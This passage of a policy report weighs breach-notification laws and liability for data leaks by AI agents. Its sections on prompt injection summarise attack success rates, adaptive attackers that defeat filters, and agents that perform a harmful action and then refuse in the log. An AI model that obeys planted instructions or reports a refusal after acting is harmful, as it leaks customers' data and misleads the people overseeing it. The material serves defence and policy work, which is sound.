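Kesari asked which provisions make a difference, a more useful question for legislators who already have a law. For each provision, Kesari compared a state that adopted it with a mix of states without it, weighted so that their combined identity theft reports had closely followed the adopting state's beforehand. The estimated effect is the gap that opened between them after adoption.

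| Provision | Estimated change in identity theft reports |
|---|---|
| Companies must give notice if encrypted data leak together with the key | −11.5% |
| Companies must notify a state regulator | −9.6% |
| The law sets a fixed deadline for notice | −9.3% |
| Companies must notify credit reporting agencies | −7.7% |
| Companies must notify affected people (the basic duty) | −5.6% |
| Affected people can sue under the law | −3.4% |
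| Companies must give notice even if they judge the risk to be low | +4.9% |

The estimate for the basic duty is close to the 2011 figure, but it comes from much the same data, so it isn't independent confirmation. The results also suggest that notifying a regulator achieves more than notifying consumers alone, and that requiring notice of low-risk breaches does harm. An earlier abstract, reproduced in Public Citizen's *Study examines whether data breach notification laws work*, gave the increase from requiring notice of low-risk breaches as 4%.

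The order of the table is at best a rough guide, and the decimal places overstate the precision of the estimates. Kesari's summary gives no margins of error, so readers cannot tell whether 9.6% is really different from 5.6%. The estimate for deadlines rests on the poorest overall match between real and artificial states. States also tend to change several provisions at once, which makes it hard to separate the effect of each.

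The increase for low-risk breaches could occur because more notices lead more people to report thefts that would have happened anyway. Kesari finds little evidence for this, partly because the basic duty to notify did not raise reports. It could also be that people who receive many unimportant notices ignore the important ones.

The article's estimate that this increase costs $345 million appears to be wrong. Applying Kesari's method to 5.15 extra reports per 100,000 people gives about $117 million.

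### The number of breaches

The number of breaches is harder to study than identity theft. Companies can keep breaches secret until their state passes a law, so the number made public can rise afterwards even if fewer happen. For this reason, Romanosky and colleagues decided that analysing breach counts directly was unlikely to be useful. Vaaler and Greenwood describe a 2017 paper by Nieuwesteeg which found that the laws increased the number of notifications, but that companies still reported very few breaches overall. Bisogni, Asghari and Van Eeten also point out that an unknown number of breaches remain hidden.

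Vaaler and Greenwood tested whether breach notification laws reduce breaches, using a database that the Privacy Rights Clearinghouse, a California non-profit, has kept since 2005. They compared the fifty states and the District of Columbia over 15 years and found no significant fall in the number of breaches or records exposed after states adopted these laws. The result was the same for outside attacks and employee mistakes, for smaller companies, and for laws that let individuals sue.

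The main objection to this result is that fourteen states began publishing breach reports during the period, which made breaches there easier to find and could have hidden a real decline. Leaving out reports from state attorneys general did not change the result, and neither did looking only at health breaches, many of which companies report to the federal government. The database still omits breaches that nobody disclosed, and it sometimes assigns all the records in a breach to the state where the company is based.

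Vaaler and Greenwood overstate their result when they call it a precise estimate of no effect. Their estimate for the number of breaches is consistent with anything from a fall of about 24% to a rise of about 21%. The study could easily have missed a 10% reduction in breaches, which would make a law well worth having. For the number of records, they treated any change below a set threshold as negligible, but that threshold was nearly a sixfold increase or a fall of more than 80%.

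A newer paper, *Privacy Breaches and the Effect of Customer Notification* (Kim, Wang and Wu, 2024), reaches the opposite conclusion. It also uses the different dates on which states adopted their laws, but it looks at breaches at individual firms instead of state totals, and it finds a significant reduction that varies from firm to firm. Such a reduction might not show up in state totals if the laws changed the behaviour of only some companies. Both papers depend on breaches that became known, however, so neither can rule out that the laws changed how often companies disclose. The question remains open, and the two results may not conflict, because the first paper's margin of error is wide.

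### Security effort and lost customers

Companies rarely publish what they spend on security, and spending is a poor measure of effort, since a company can buy expensive software and configure it badly. Outsiders can check whether a firm keeps its web servers up to date, but that is only one kind of effort. Romanosky and colleagues cite a 2007 study by a law clinic, which found that companies invested in security after the laws took effect but could not establish how much they would have invested anyway.

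Most researchers have therefore studied incentives instead. If customers leave a company after a breach, or investors sell its shares, other companies have a reason to avoid breaches.

*Sound and Fury, Signifying Nothing?* (Hydari, Liang and Telang, 2024) tested this at Home Depot, the largest American home improvement chain, where criminals stole about 56 million card numbers from customers in 2014. It used records of debit card purchases at 302 stores over 20 weeks, beginning nine weeks before the news broke. Because all the stores belonged to the breached company, the paper compared the 188 that had a branch of its main rival, Lowe's, within three miles with the 114 that did not. Angry customers could switch more easily if there was a Lowe's nearby.

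The estimated difference in sales between Home Depot stores near a rival and the others was zero to two decimal places. But its standard error was 0.09 on a logarithmic scale, so sales at the stores near a rival could have fallen by as much as 16%, or risen by 19%, compared with the others. A retailer would regard a fall of even 5% as serious. The estimate for the number of visits is more precise, and makes a fall of more than about 5% unlikely. So customers near a rival didn't leave Home Depot in large numbers, although a smaller loss remains possible.

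The design also can't detect a loss that all the stores shared. If shoppers everywhere postponed buying a new kitchen, sales would have fallen both at stores near a Lowe's and at stores far from one.

The Home Depot breach is also an awkward test of disclosure laws because the public learned of it from the journalist Brian Krebs, not from a legal notice. Banks generally cover fraud on stolen cards, so customers had little to fear from shopping there again. Hydari and colleagues conclude that the laws may be ineffective, but one breach at one retailer is not enough evidence for that conclusion. They describe another study, by Janakiraman and colleagues, of a retailer that sold through several channels, only one of which was breached. Affected customers spent less in that channel and moved to the others, and the effect faded with time.

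Romanosky and colleagues cite a 2006 study that found a company's shares fell by about 0.6% on the day it disclosed a privacy breach, and soon recovered. For a company worth $10 billion, that is a temporary paper loss of $60 million. They also mention the retailer TJ Maxx, which reported costs of $178 million from a breach it disclosed in 2007. A year later, its quarterly profits were up 47%.

All this suggests that the fear of losing customers or market value is a weak reason for companies to invest in security. Legal costs, the cost of sending notices and the attention of regulators still give them reasons to invest.

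### What people do after a notice

A notice protects people only if they act on it. Romanosky and colleagues collected some evidence on this, all of it from before 2010:

- After a breach at the data broker ChoicePoint, fewer than 10% of the 163,000 people affected took up free credit monitoring.
- In an FTC survey, 44% of identity theft victims had ignored breach notification letters.
- In a 2008 survey by the Ponemon Institute, 77% of respondents were concerned about losing personal information, but only 47% had used free or subsidised credit monitoring.

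The gap between the first and last figures is typical of this kind of evidence, since people may overstate in surveys what they did to protect themselves. Even by the higher figure, more than half of people remain unprotected. Some had good reason not to act, because the risk described in a letter about a stolen laptop, for example, may never materialise.

Notification letters have often been poor as well. According to Romanosky and colleagues, very few letters in an early sample told people which of their data the company had lost. California responded in 2016 by requiring clear headings on what had happened and what the recipient could do. Vaaler and Greenwood report that Kesari found a significant fall in medical identity theft there afterwards. This finding covers only one state and one type of crime, but it fits the idea that clearer notices work better.

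People sometimes respond to breaches in ways not recommended in the notice. Kesari describes a working paper by Strahilevitz and Liu in which people who heard about a local breach temporarily paid with cash more often and put off some purchases. This suggests that breach news affects people even if they don't enrol in credit monitoring.

Notice fatigue is plausible given how many notices organisations send. The AEPD's *Notificaciones de Brechas de Datos Personales* (2026) reports that organisations in Spain notified, or planned to notify, about 209 million people of breaches in 2025, up from under 97 million in 2024. The 2025 figure is equivalent to more than four notices for each of Spain's roughly 49 million residents, though some recipients may live abroad.

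These numbers cover notices sent and don't measure whether people read them. Researchers could test for fatigue directly by sending different numbers of notices to similar groups of people and recording who froze their credit or changed a password. The closest existing evidence is indirect. Kesari's result on low-risk breaches fits with fatigue, as does the early fall in identity theft followed by an uncertain later record. Romanosky and colleagues suggest that people may have taken more care at first and then become desensitised. Both patterns have other explanations, so fatigue is a reasonable worry, but nobody has demonstrated it yet.

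### What regulators do with the reports

Kesari estimates that notifying a regulator reduces identity theft by nearly 10%. The study's method can't show why, but Kesari mentions several possible reasons. State attorneys general can take action against the company, sometimes together, as in the $148 million settlement with Uber, which had concealed a breach for about a year. At least six states post the notices online. A company may take more care if it expects a lawyer at the attorney general's office to read its report.

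There appears to be no comparable study of whether the GDPR has reduced breaches or harm in Europe. The American method depends on states adopting laws at different times, but the GDPR applied across the EU from the same day in May 2018. Few countries had reliable counts from before then. Europe does have records of the notifications, and Spain's are unusually detailed.

The Spanish agency received 2,933 notifications in 2024 and 2,765 in 2025, a fall of about 6%, while the number of people whom organisations told about breaches more than doubled. From March to June 2026 it received 2,527 notifications, nearly as many as in all of 2025, but the number of people told didn't rise with them. Organisations told 22 million people in February, when the agency received 287 notifications, and about 7 million in March, when it received 786. A breach at a supplier with many clients could explain this,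 since every client that is a controller has to report separately. The number of notifications is therefore a poor guide to how many people a breach has affected.

The number of reports is also a poor guide to the number of breaches. Of the 477 reports that organisations submitted through the agency's online form in June 2026, 185 updated an earlier report. If the share of updates was similar in 2025, the 11 cases that the agency sent for investigation that year were about one in 250 reports but one in 150 breaches.

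According to apd.cat, the agency focuses on organisations that show signs of carelessness or have failed in their basic duties, and does not aim to penalise those that report. This makes sense, because a company that expected a fine for every report would be tempted to keep quiet. Vaaler and Greenwood cite a theoretical paper by Laube and Böhme, which found that mandatory reporting is unlikely to reduce breaches much because regulators find it hard to set the right level of audits and penalties.

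The reports can be useful even though the agency investigates few of them. The agency publishes monthly figures on causes, so other organisations can see, for example, that 201 of June's 477 reports involved unauthorised access to a computer system and 133 involved phishing. It could also use the reports to spot problems that many companies share. No study has measured how much good this does.

The EU has proposed requiring reports to regulators only for high-risk breaches. In the Spanish figures for June, organisations rated the likely consequences for people as high or very high in only 24 of the 477 reports, and as low in 324. Severity is only one part of risk, and organisations have an interest in rating their own breaches as mild. Still, under the proposal, regulators might no longer hear about most of the breaches reported to them today.

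Kesari's results are some reason to regret this, because notifying regulators was among the provisions that seemed to work best. They are also a reason to support it, because requiring notices of low-risk breaches seemed to do harm, though that result applies mainly to letters to consumers. The research is little help in judging the proposal to extend the deadline from 72 to 96 hours, because Kesari compared laws that had a deadline, usually 45 to 90 days, with laws that had none.

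### What applies to leaks through AI agents

None of these studies involved an AI agent, and nearly all of them measured harm by counting identity theft. That measure suits the leak of the wine merchant's American records, which include driver's licence numbers. It suits the European records much less, because a criminal would use them for scam emails, which the FTC would normally count as fraud rather than identity theft.

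Romanosky and colleagues treated fraud reports as a stand-in for causes of identity theft other than breaches, and adjusted for them. Their estimated 6% fall in identity theft therefore doesn't count scams that people avoided because a notice had warned them. Vaaler and Greenwood made four estimates of the laws' effect on fraud. Three were decreases too small to distinguish from chance, and one was an increase of about 19%. The claim that notices prevent scams thus rests more on common sense than on data.

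Agents that search a company's mail and files, like Copilot, may leak a complaint to the personnel department or a discussion of someone's illness. A credit freeze doesn't help with that kind of leak. Knowing about it may still matter a great deal to the person, who might want to warn her family or seek compensation, but a study of identity theft would not measure that benefit.

The encryption result may apply more closely to AI agents. Laws that require notice when a thief takes the key along with the encrypted data had the largest estimated effect in Kesari's table. An agent that can read a customer database effectively has the key, so the lesson for legislators would be that encryption in storage shouldn't excuse a company from reporting an agent's leak. This is an analogy, though, because Kesari's estimate comes from ordinary thefts.

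Washington's proposed notice rule for AI agents is harder to judge. It would probably lead to more notices, and Kesari's result on low-risk breaches is a reason for caution about them. That result is not strong enough to decide whether the rule should be adopted, but it does support reporting minor incidents only to the attorney general.

Regulators would also need better reporting forms. Spain's form has 17 categories for how a breach happened, and none is for AI agents. The wine merchant could reasonably choose unauthorised access to a system, data sent by mistake or a technical fault. If fifty merchants with the same vendor chose different categories, the agency's statistics would not show that one product caused all fifty leaks.

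That shared product is the biggest difference between agent leaks and the breaches in these studies. The laws put pressure on the company that lost the data, here the merchant, but the merchant can't repair its vendor's agent, and the vendor would lose only one subscription even if every customer left the merchant.

Some evidence suggests that requiring vendors to tell deployers about flaws might work better. Romanosky and colleagues cite a 2007 paper by Telang and Wattal, which found that software vendors' share prices fell when someone announced flaws in their products. Hydari and colleagues describe research by Zhuang and colleagues in which firms improved their security after learning about their own weaknesses. A duty on vendors would make use of both effects, since the news would reach investors as well as deployers, who can change the settings. The support is thin, because neither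 study tested a legal duty or dealt with AI.

A duty on vendors to disclose flaws would be difficult to evaluate with the methods researchers have used so far. If Washington imposed one and a vendor responded by fixing its agent, customers in Oregon would receive the same fix on the same day. A comparison of the two states would find no difference, however well the law had worked. Researchers would have to compare products instead, for example by recording how quickly vendors closed known routes for leaks before and after the duty took effect. Vendors would need to keep and publish the dates of their fixes.

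## Who can prevent these leaks at the lowest cost

The model provider, the vendor and the wine merchant could each have made the leak less likely, but at different costs. Economists who study accident law argue that the law should put the cost of an accident on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply. Both sides in the dispute over vendor liability rely on this idea, and they disagree mainly about who that is.

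### The Hand formula and the least-cost avoider

*United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947) concerned a barge that broke loose in New York harbour in January 1944, hit a tanker and sank. Its attendant had gone ashore the day before, and Judge Learned Hand had to decide whether the owner was partly at fault for leaving it unattended. His opinion compares the burden of a precaution (B) with the probability of an accident (P) multiplied by the loss it would cause (L). Omitting the precaution is negligent if B is less than P × L. Economists apply the test to one precaution at a time, and count only the part of the expected loss (P × L) that the precaution removes.

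In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), Guido Calabresi, a legal scholar who later became a federal judge, argued for placing losses on the least-cost avoider, the party that could have prevented the harm at the lowest total cost. He wanted to minimize the combined cost of accidents and their prevention. A court following Calabresi only has to decide which party is best placed to compare a precaution's costs with its benefits and act on the result, while the Hand formula requires the court to make that comparison itself. Calabresi's approach may be easier to apply to a technology that judges know little about.

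### An invented vendor with 1,000 deployers

Suppose a vendor sells its support agent to 1,000 deployers. Each has a 2% chance per year of a leak that costs $500,000. A safer default, such as letting the agent write only to approved recipients, would remove 60% of the expected loss.

| Yearly amount | Per deployer | All 1,000 deployers |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss from leaks | $10,000 | $10 million |
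| Loss the safer default removes | $6,000 | $6 million |
| Cost if the vendor builds it once | $3,000 | $3 million |
| Cost if each deployer builds its own | $8,000 | $8 million |

No deployer would spend $8,000 to prevent $6,000 in losses, and under the Hand formula none would be negligent for refusing. A court that looked only at the deployers would find nobody at fault, even though the vendor could prevent $6 million in losses by spending $3 million. The vendor is the least-cost avoider because it can do the work once for all the deployers.

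The result depends on the 2% yearly chance of a leak. The vendor's work pays for itself if that chance is above 1%, while a deployer's own work does so only above about 2.7%. Between those figures, the vendor should act and no deployer would. Below 1%, nobody should build the default.

The default will also block some messages that deployers wanted to send, a cost that doesn't appear in the vendor's budget. If that lost usefulness comes to $4,000 per deployer, or $4 million in all, the full cost is $7 million, which is more than the $6 million the default saves. A vendor that had to pay for every leak might ship it anyway, since it would save $6 million by spending $3 million and its customers would bear the other $4 million. It would hold back only if enough customers left or demanded a lower price.

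The lost usefulness probably differs between deployers. Suppose 200 deployers write to new people all day and would lose $20,000 each from the default, while the other 800 would lose nothing. If those 200 switch it off, they return to their old level of risk, and the other 800 still avoid $4.8 million of losses for the vendor's $3 million. This is a good economic reason to prefer a default that customers can change over a fixed restriction.

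### When bargaining would solve the problem

In *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960), the economist Ronald Coase discussed a rancher whose cattle stray onto a neighbouring farmer's crops. Suppose a $50 fence would prevent $80 of damage. If bargaining costs nothing, the fence will be built whether or not the rancher is liable for the damage. The rancher pays for it if liable, and the farmer pays if not.

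The same could happen with the agent. If the contract leaves all losses with the deployers, the default is worth $6,000 a year to each of them and costs the vendor $3,000 per deployer. Even with no liability, the vendor could charge $4,000 more for a safer agent, and both sides would gain.

This works only if deployers can tell a safer agent from one that its vendor merely calls safe, but as Schneier argued, buyers can rarely judge security.

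It also works only if the deployer bears the whole loss. Suppose $300,000 of each $500,000 falls on customers whose data leaked and who never file a claim. The deployer's own expected loss is then $4,000, the default saves it $2,400, and even a well-informed deployer would not pay $3,000 for it. The customers would gladly contribute, but they take no part in the negotiation and usually don't know that an agent is handling their records. Better information for buyers therefore wouldn't be enough. The deployer or the vendor would also have to be liable for the customers' losses.

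### When both companies have to take care

Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, distinguished in a 1980 article between accidents that only one side can prevent and those where the care of both sides matters. The vendor and the deployer can both act to prevent an agent leak, but customers can do almost nothing.

Suppose the merchant could delete its old licence numbers for $500 a year, and that this would cut the cost of a leak from $500,000 to $400,000. With the vendor's default in place, the chance of a leak is 0.8%, so deleting the numbers saves $800 on average, which is still more than it costs. But if the vendor had to pay for every leak regardless of what the merchant did, the merchant would have no financial reason to delete them.

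A negligence rule can get both the vendor and the merchant to take care, because a vendor that has taken reasonable precautions owes nothing and the merchant then bears the remaining losses. Strict liability can have the same effect if courts reduce what a careless merchant recovers. Under either rule, courts must be able to determine what reasonable care was. Shavell also pointed out that a negligence rule gives a party that meets the standard no reason to do less of a risky activity. A careful vendor could keep selling its agent to businesses that would be better off without one.

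### How often current agents follow planted instructions

Published tests could give buyers some of the information they lack. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), a safety report on its Claude Fable 5.1 model, includes results on 1,804 attacks that the security company Gray Swan selected from public competitions because they worked against several models. An attacker with 15 tries succeeded 1.0% of the time against Fable 5.1, compared with 9.2% for the best model from another developer and between 24% and 53% for most of the rest. Gray Swan ran the tests, but the comparison appears in Anthropic's own report, so buyers would want confirmation from another source. If the differences are roughly right, a vendor can greatly reduce its customers' risk through its choice of model.

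Success rates that low still matter because sending email is free. Anthropic points out that an attacker can send the same message to a thousand inboxes instead of picking one victim. If each agent that reads it has a 0.1% chance of obeying, which was Fable 5.1's rate for a single try, the attacker can expect about one leak.

Anthropic also warns that fixed collections of attacks give false reassurance, because real attackers revise attacks that fail. It therefore reports some tests in which an automated attacker had prepared against the same scenarios and others that reuse attacks developed against an older model. The extra safeguards in the table are mainly probes that check incoming text for planted instructions. In the browser test, they also include a filter that blocks dangerous actions.

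| Fable 5.1 test | Tries per scenario | Without extra safeguards | With extra safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, earlier attacker | 200 | 9.3% of tries, 31 of 40 scenarios | 2.1% of tries, 18 of 40 scenarios |
| Coding, stronger attacker | 200 | 56.9% of tries, 38 of 40 scenarios | 12.8% of tries, 36 of 40 scenarios |
| Operating a computer screen | 200 | 0.07% of tries, 2 of 14 scenarios | 0.07% of tries, 2 of 14 scenarios |
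| Web browser | 10 | 2.6% of tries, 10 of 110 scenarios | No successes |

The value of the safeguards depends on the attacker. They cut the stronger coding attacker's successful attempts by 77%, more than the 60% in the invented example. But the number of scenarios in which that attacker succeeded at least once fell only 5%, from 38 to 36. The 77% figure applies to a deployer that receives one stray malicious email, while a deployer targeted by a determined criminal has to rely on the 5% figure. Anthropic calls this attacker highly permissive because it trained on the test scenarios themselves, which real criminals can't do.

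These results show how little a deployer can control. Anthropic automatically passes some requests that resemble hacking to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. In the test with the stronger coding attacker, about 64% of requests went to Opus 4.8, and every successful attack came through it. None of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a leak or any other harmful action. Anthropic says it is working on how its filters interact, which neither a vendor nor a deployer such as a wine merchant could do.

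Other measurements are higher. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that instructions hidden in outside content, the kind of attack the wine merchant's agent faces, worked between 2.9% and 3.8% of the time on the three GPT-5.6 models. It also reports that OpenAI's automated attacker succeeded about 0.05% of the time when it addressed GPT-5.6 Sol directly in chat.

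Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)*, built working copies of more than 50 common services, including Gmail and Salesforce, and tested agents on them with an automated attacker that refined its methods. Attacks planted by an outsider succeeded 55.7% of the time against agents built with Google's toolkit and about a quarter of the time against Anthropic's Claude Code, the most robust product. Some of these attacks came through tampered tools and add-on instructions, which worked better than text in ordinary messages. A stranger writing to a wine shop could rarely plant those. However, email and chat were among the easiest services to attack, while agents handling payments were more cautious. Some agents also carried out the harmful action and then refused, so a refusal in a log doesn't prove that no data leaked.

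Models are quickly getting better at resisting planted instructions. Claude Opus 4.6 came out in February 2026. According to VentureBeat, an attacker with 200 tries got through to it in 78.6% of cases without safeguards and 57.1% with them when it was operating a computer screen. Seven months later, Fable 5.1 followed planted instructions in 2 of 2,800 tries at the same kind of work, although the two tests may not have been identical.

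None of these rates can replace the 2% in the invented example. They measure how often an attack works once launched. The chance of a leak also depends on how often criminals attack ordinary deployers, and nobody has published that figure.

### Why no model is likely to be immune

*AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, 2026) argues that agents could still fall for these attacks even if they could tell instructions from data. Suppose the merchant's agent receives an email saying that the accounts department has approved sending this month's order list to a new delivery firm. The agent should send the list if the claim is true, but doing so would be a leak if it is false. The email could be identical in both cases, so an agent that has only the email can't tell whether the claim is true. Any fixed policy for handling such emails will therefore sometimes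 obey a thief or ignore a genuine approval.

Their experiments support the argument. A fixed set of attacks succeeded less than 1% of the time against an email assistant, but an attacker that kept adjusting the story around its request succeeded 96.7% of the time. Two widely used detection filters did little better than guessing at separating emails that claimed some authority from otherwise identical emails that claimed none.

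Training a model to resist prompt injection can backfire. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian asked an older open model only to summarise a user's mail, and it sent replies anyway in about half of cases. A version of the same model trained against prompt injection sent replies in more than 85%. In another test, that version warned the user about 54.6% of planted instructions, compared with 89.8% for the original. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian suggest that the training taught the model to ignore familiar attack wording rather than to consider what the user had authorised.

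The argument is informal and covers only agents that cannot check a claim, whereas a clerk can ask the accounts department. It implies that complete safety requires giving up some legitimate work, but agents could still become much safer.

### What limits outside the model achieve

If the model can't be relied on to stop leaks, ordinary software has to. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (Deep, Emmons and colleagues, 2026) tested defences by hiding three secrets in a chatbot's instructions and letting an automated attacker try to extract them, with ten attempts per round for up to 500 rounds. Defences that relied on the model to protect itself all failed within 300 rounds. The first to fail, a screen for suspicious messages, lasted 39 rounds. The only single defence that held was a fixed program that checked each answer for the secret text before releasing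 it. It let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks.

Most of the paper's authors work for Swept AI, which sells tests of this kind. Their task was simpler than the merchant's, because an agent should never send out a password and a program can block it every time. An agent should send a customer's address only when writing to that customer. The merchant's filter would therefore have to compare each record with the recipient, which ordinary software can also do if somebody has written the rule.

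Such limits reduce the number of tasks an agent completes. In 2025 researchers at Google, Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich presented CaMeL, a design in which one model plans the work from the user's request alone, and a second model, which can't use tools, reads the outside material. Separate software tracks where each piece of data came from and checks it against security rules before any tool runs. CaMeL completed 77% of a standard set of tasks, about a twelfth fewer than the 84% an unprotected agent completed. If the merchant's agent is worth roughly the $40,000 a year it costs, losing a twelfth of its work would cost about $3,300 a year, close to the $4,000 in the invented example.

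Alizadeh and colleagues found a similar trade-off with simpler defences. They tested four on an older OpenAI model, GPT-4o, and three reduced the number of banking tasks the agent completed even when nobody was attacking it. One of the defences, tool filtering, lets the agent use only the tools a task needs. That would do little for the merchant, because answering a customer's question normally requires both searching the database and sending an email. The researchers who built the test had earlier found that some defences improved performance, so the effect seems to depend heavily on the task.

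### The rule of 2

The AEPD's rule of 2 bars an unsupervised agent from combining all three abilities that make a leak possible. The agent may have two of them, but the rule sets a condition for each pair.

| What the agent can do | Condition | What the wine merchant could run |
|---|---|---|
| Read unchecked material and reach sensitive data | No automatic action, inside or outside the organisation, without human supervision | The agent drafts replies and a clerk sends them |
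| Reach sensitive data and act automatically | Only information whose integrity and security somebody guarantees | The agent sends delivery notices from the order system and reads no email |
| Read unchecked material and act automatically | No access to sensitive or personal data | The agent answers questions about wines and opening hours |

"Action" here includes changing the agent's own long-term memory or copying sensitive information elsewhere in the organisation. An agent that only drafts replies could still break the rule if it saved notes from a stranger's email for later use.

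Supervision is the expensive part. If a clerk who costs $20 an hour spends 30 seconds on each draft, checking 100 drafts a day for 300 days costs $5,000 a year. Checking 200 drafts a day costs $10,000, as much as a deployer's expected loss in the invented example. A shop that busy would do better to have the clerk check only unusual messages, such as those going to a new address or containing more than one customer's details.

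The AEPD treats the rule as a starting point for cybersecurity. An agent that complies may still look up more personal data than its task needs. The AEPD also warns against blaming the human supervisor for design faults. A clerk who approves 200 drafts a day will eventually approve a bad one, and the organisation remains responsible for choosing and setting up the agent with care.

A cheaper limit might work nearly as well for the merchant. The vendor could let the agent see only the records of the customer who is writing, and send replies only to the address on file. The agent would still have all three abilities, so this wouldn't satisfy the rule of 2, but a successful attack would expose the details of one customer instead of 12,000. Few support questions require anyone else's details. In the Hand formula, this limit reduces the size of the loss but not its probability.

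### Which company should take which measure

| Measure | Who can do it most cheaply | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Train the model to resist planted instructions | Model provider | Only the provider can retrain it, and every agent on the model benefits |
| Choose a resistant model and test the finished agent against attackers that adapt | Vendor | One round of tests serves every deployer |
| Scan incoming text and block suspicious actions | Model provider or vendor | Either can build the filter once |
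| Restrict recipients and look-ups, and require approval | Vendor builds the limits and switches them on; deployer adjusts them | Building is cheap to do once, but only the deployer knows whom it needs to write to |
| Close hidden routes out, such as automatic web requests | Vendor | Deployers can't see them |
| Delete or disconnect data the agent doesn't need | Deployer | The vendor may not know the data exist |
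| Check drafts and surprising claims | Deployer | Its staff can ask a colleague whether a claim is true |

The model provider can make its model harder to fool, which helps many agents at once because so many run on the same few models. But it is badly placed to decide what a particular agent should be allowed to do, because it usually doesn't know whether the agent is answering a wine shop's customers or a hospital's, or whether the agent can send email.

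Once the vendor has built limits on recipients and look-ups, the merchant can become the least-cost avoider. Building such a limit alone might cost the merchant $8,000, while adjusting the vendor's might take an afternoon. A merchant that switched off a working limit for convenience would then be the party that could have prevented the leak most cheaply, but a merchant whose vendor offered no limit would not. A company that builds its own agent from a toolkit is both vendor and deployer, so the vendor's measures become its own.

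Whether a customer should pay for its own limits also depends on how much a leak would cost it. Suppose a bank uses the invented vendor's agent and faces the same 2% chance of a leak, but the leak would cost it $50 million. Removing 60% of that risk is worth $600,000 a year. If the vendor offers no limits, the bank should pay for its own, even if they cost many times the $8,000 that was too much for the wine shop.

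## Whether liability leads vendors to ship safer defaults

A vendor can limit an agent's outgoing messages more cheaply than its customers can, but it may not do so if someone else pays for the leaks. No court appears to have made a vendor pay for a leak caused by a planted instruction, so the effect of liability on agents has to be inferred. The best evidence comes from industries where responsibility for a loss shifted from one party to another, and from software companies that changed their defaults before any court had found them liable.

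### Payment cards

Until October 2015, if a criminal copied the magnetic stripe of an American's card and used the copy in a shop, the bank that issued the card usually bore the loss. A chip defeats this kind of copying because it generates a new code for each payment. But chips help only if banks issue cards with them and shops have terminals that read them, so each had a reason to wait for the other.

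Card networks such as Visa and Mastercard broke the deadlock over chip cards by changing their own rules. From 1 October 2015, a shop without a chip terminal paid for counterfeit fraud on a chip card. The card's bank still paid if both it and the shop had chip technology, or if neither did. According to the Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City, chip-to-chip payments rose from under 5% of in-person card payments in 2015 to nearly 90% in 2022 for credit cards and ordinary debit cards.

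The effect on fraud is less clear. Mastercard announced that counterfeit fraud costs had fallen 54% in a year at retailers that had finished the change or nearly had, as PYMNTS's *Mastercard Says Fraud Costs Dropped 54% Since (EMV) October 2015* (2016) reports. That figure leaves out the shops without chip terminals, where copied cards still worked. The Kansas City Fed's figures cover debit cards from large banks at all shops:

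| Counterfeit fraud per $10,000 of in-person debit card spending | 2015 | 2017 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visa, Mastercard and Discover networks | $9.00 | $6.60 | $9.10 |
| Networks that traditionally require a PIN | $3.20 | $4.40 | $1.70 |

Fraud on the PIN networks fell by almost half over six years, while fraud on the Visa-type networks fell by about a quarter and then returned to its old level. In Australia and France the rate was about 10 cents.

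Criminals had got around the chip by making fake cards with deliberately damaged chips, so that the terminal fell back on the magnetic stripe. The networks had also given petrol stations until October 2020 to convert because the work was slow and expensive, according to American Banker's *EMV's proving its mettle in counterfeit reduction*.

The counterfeit rule also rewarded only the safeguard it named, the chip. Many countries combined the chip with a PIN, but the Visa-type networks in the United States accepted a signature instead and stopped requiring one in 2018. Fraud with lost or stolen debit cards on those networks rose from $1.60 per $10,000 in 2015 to $4.50 in 2021.

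Fraud moved online in many countries, but Hayashi (2025), in *Card-Not-Present Fraud Rates in the United States*, found no such surge for American debit cards. On the Visa-type networks, the fraud rate for online and other remote payments rose more in the two years before the liability shift than in the two years after it, possibly because criminals could still commit fraud in shops. The rate rose slowly over the decade, and remote spending on those networks grew fivefold, so dollar losses grew a great deal.

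The shift's effect on who paid for fraud is clearer than its effect on how much fraud there was. By 2021, shops were losing $7.90 per $10,000 of in-person spending on the Visa-type networks, and banks were losing $4.30. Hayashi, Markiewicz and Minhas (2018) had expected the shops' larger share to shrink as more of them installed terminals, but their losses rose again between 2019 and 2021. Nobody knows how much fraud there would have been without the new rule, because it applied across the country at once.

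### Bank transfers in the UK

In a payment scam, a criminal persuades someone to send them money. Because the victim authorises the payment, British banks had no general duty to refund it. Many large banks had signed a voluntary code, and in 2023 they refunded 68% of what their customers lost. Firms outside the code, apart from one bank with its own guarantee, refunded 17%.

Since October 2024, payment firms have had to refund eligible victims up to £85,000 per claim, normally within five business days. The sender's bank and the receiving bank split the cost equally. The receiving bank's half was the bigger change, because banks had generally paid nothing toward losses from accounts that criminals opened with them.

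Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), commissioned by the regulator, found that the value of scams through the main transfer system was about 21% lower in the rule's first year than in 2023, a fall of £73 million a year. The evaluation had no comparison group, but the pattern of the fall suggests that the rule contributed. The five firms that had received the most scam money relative to their payments cut that proportion by between 52% and 94%. The five that had received the least cut theirs by at most 23%, and some did not cut it at all.

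Some of that pattern could be chance, since firms tend to look better after an unusually bad year. But the worst receivers had taken in 25 to 40 times as much scam money as the best for the same volume of payments, and one bad year is unlikely to explain a gap that wide. Firms also told the evaluators that the rule had prompted or sped up their spending on fraud controls.

The evaluation also allows a rare comparison of liability with disclosure, because the regulator had started publishing the large banks' scam records in October 2023. Banks used the figures to compare themselves with rivals but did not treat them as a main reason to spend money. There was no clear sign that customers left banks with poor records.

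Firms spent an extra £44 million to £56 million a year on prevention and administration, which reduces the gain to a net £17 million to £29 million. Scams involving payments abroad, which the rule doesn't cover, grew by £39 million a year between 2023 and 2025. If the rule caused all of that growth, and if scams that victims have yet to report fell as much as the others, the net result is between a loss of £4 million and a gain of £8 million. Frontier Economics still thinks the true figure is positive, because scams would probably have increased without the rule.

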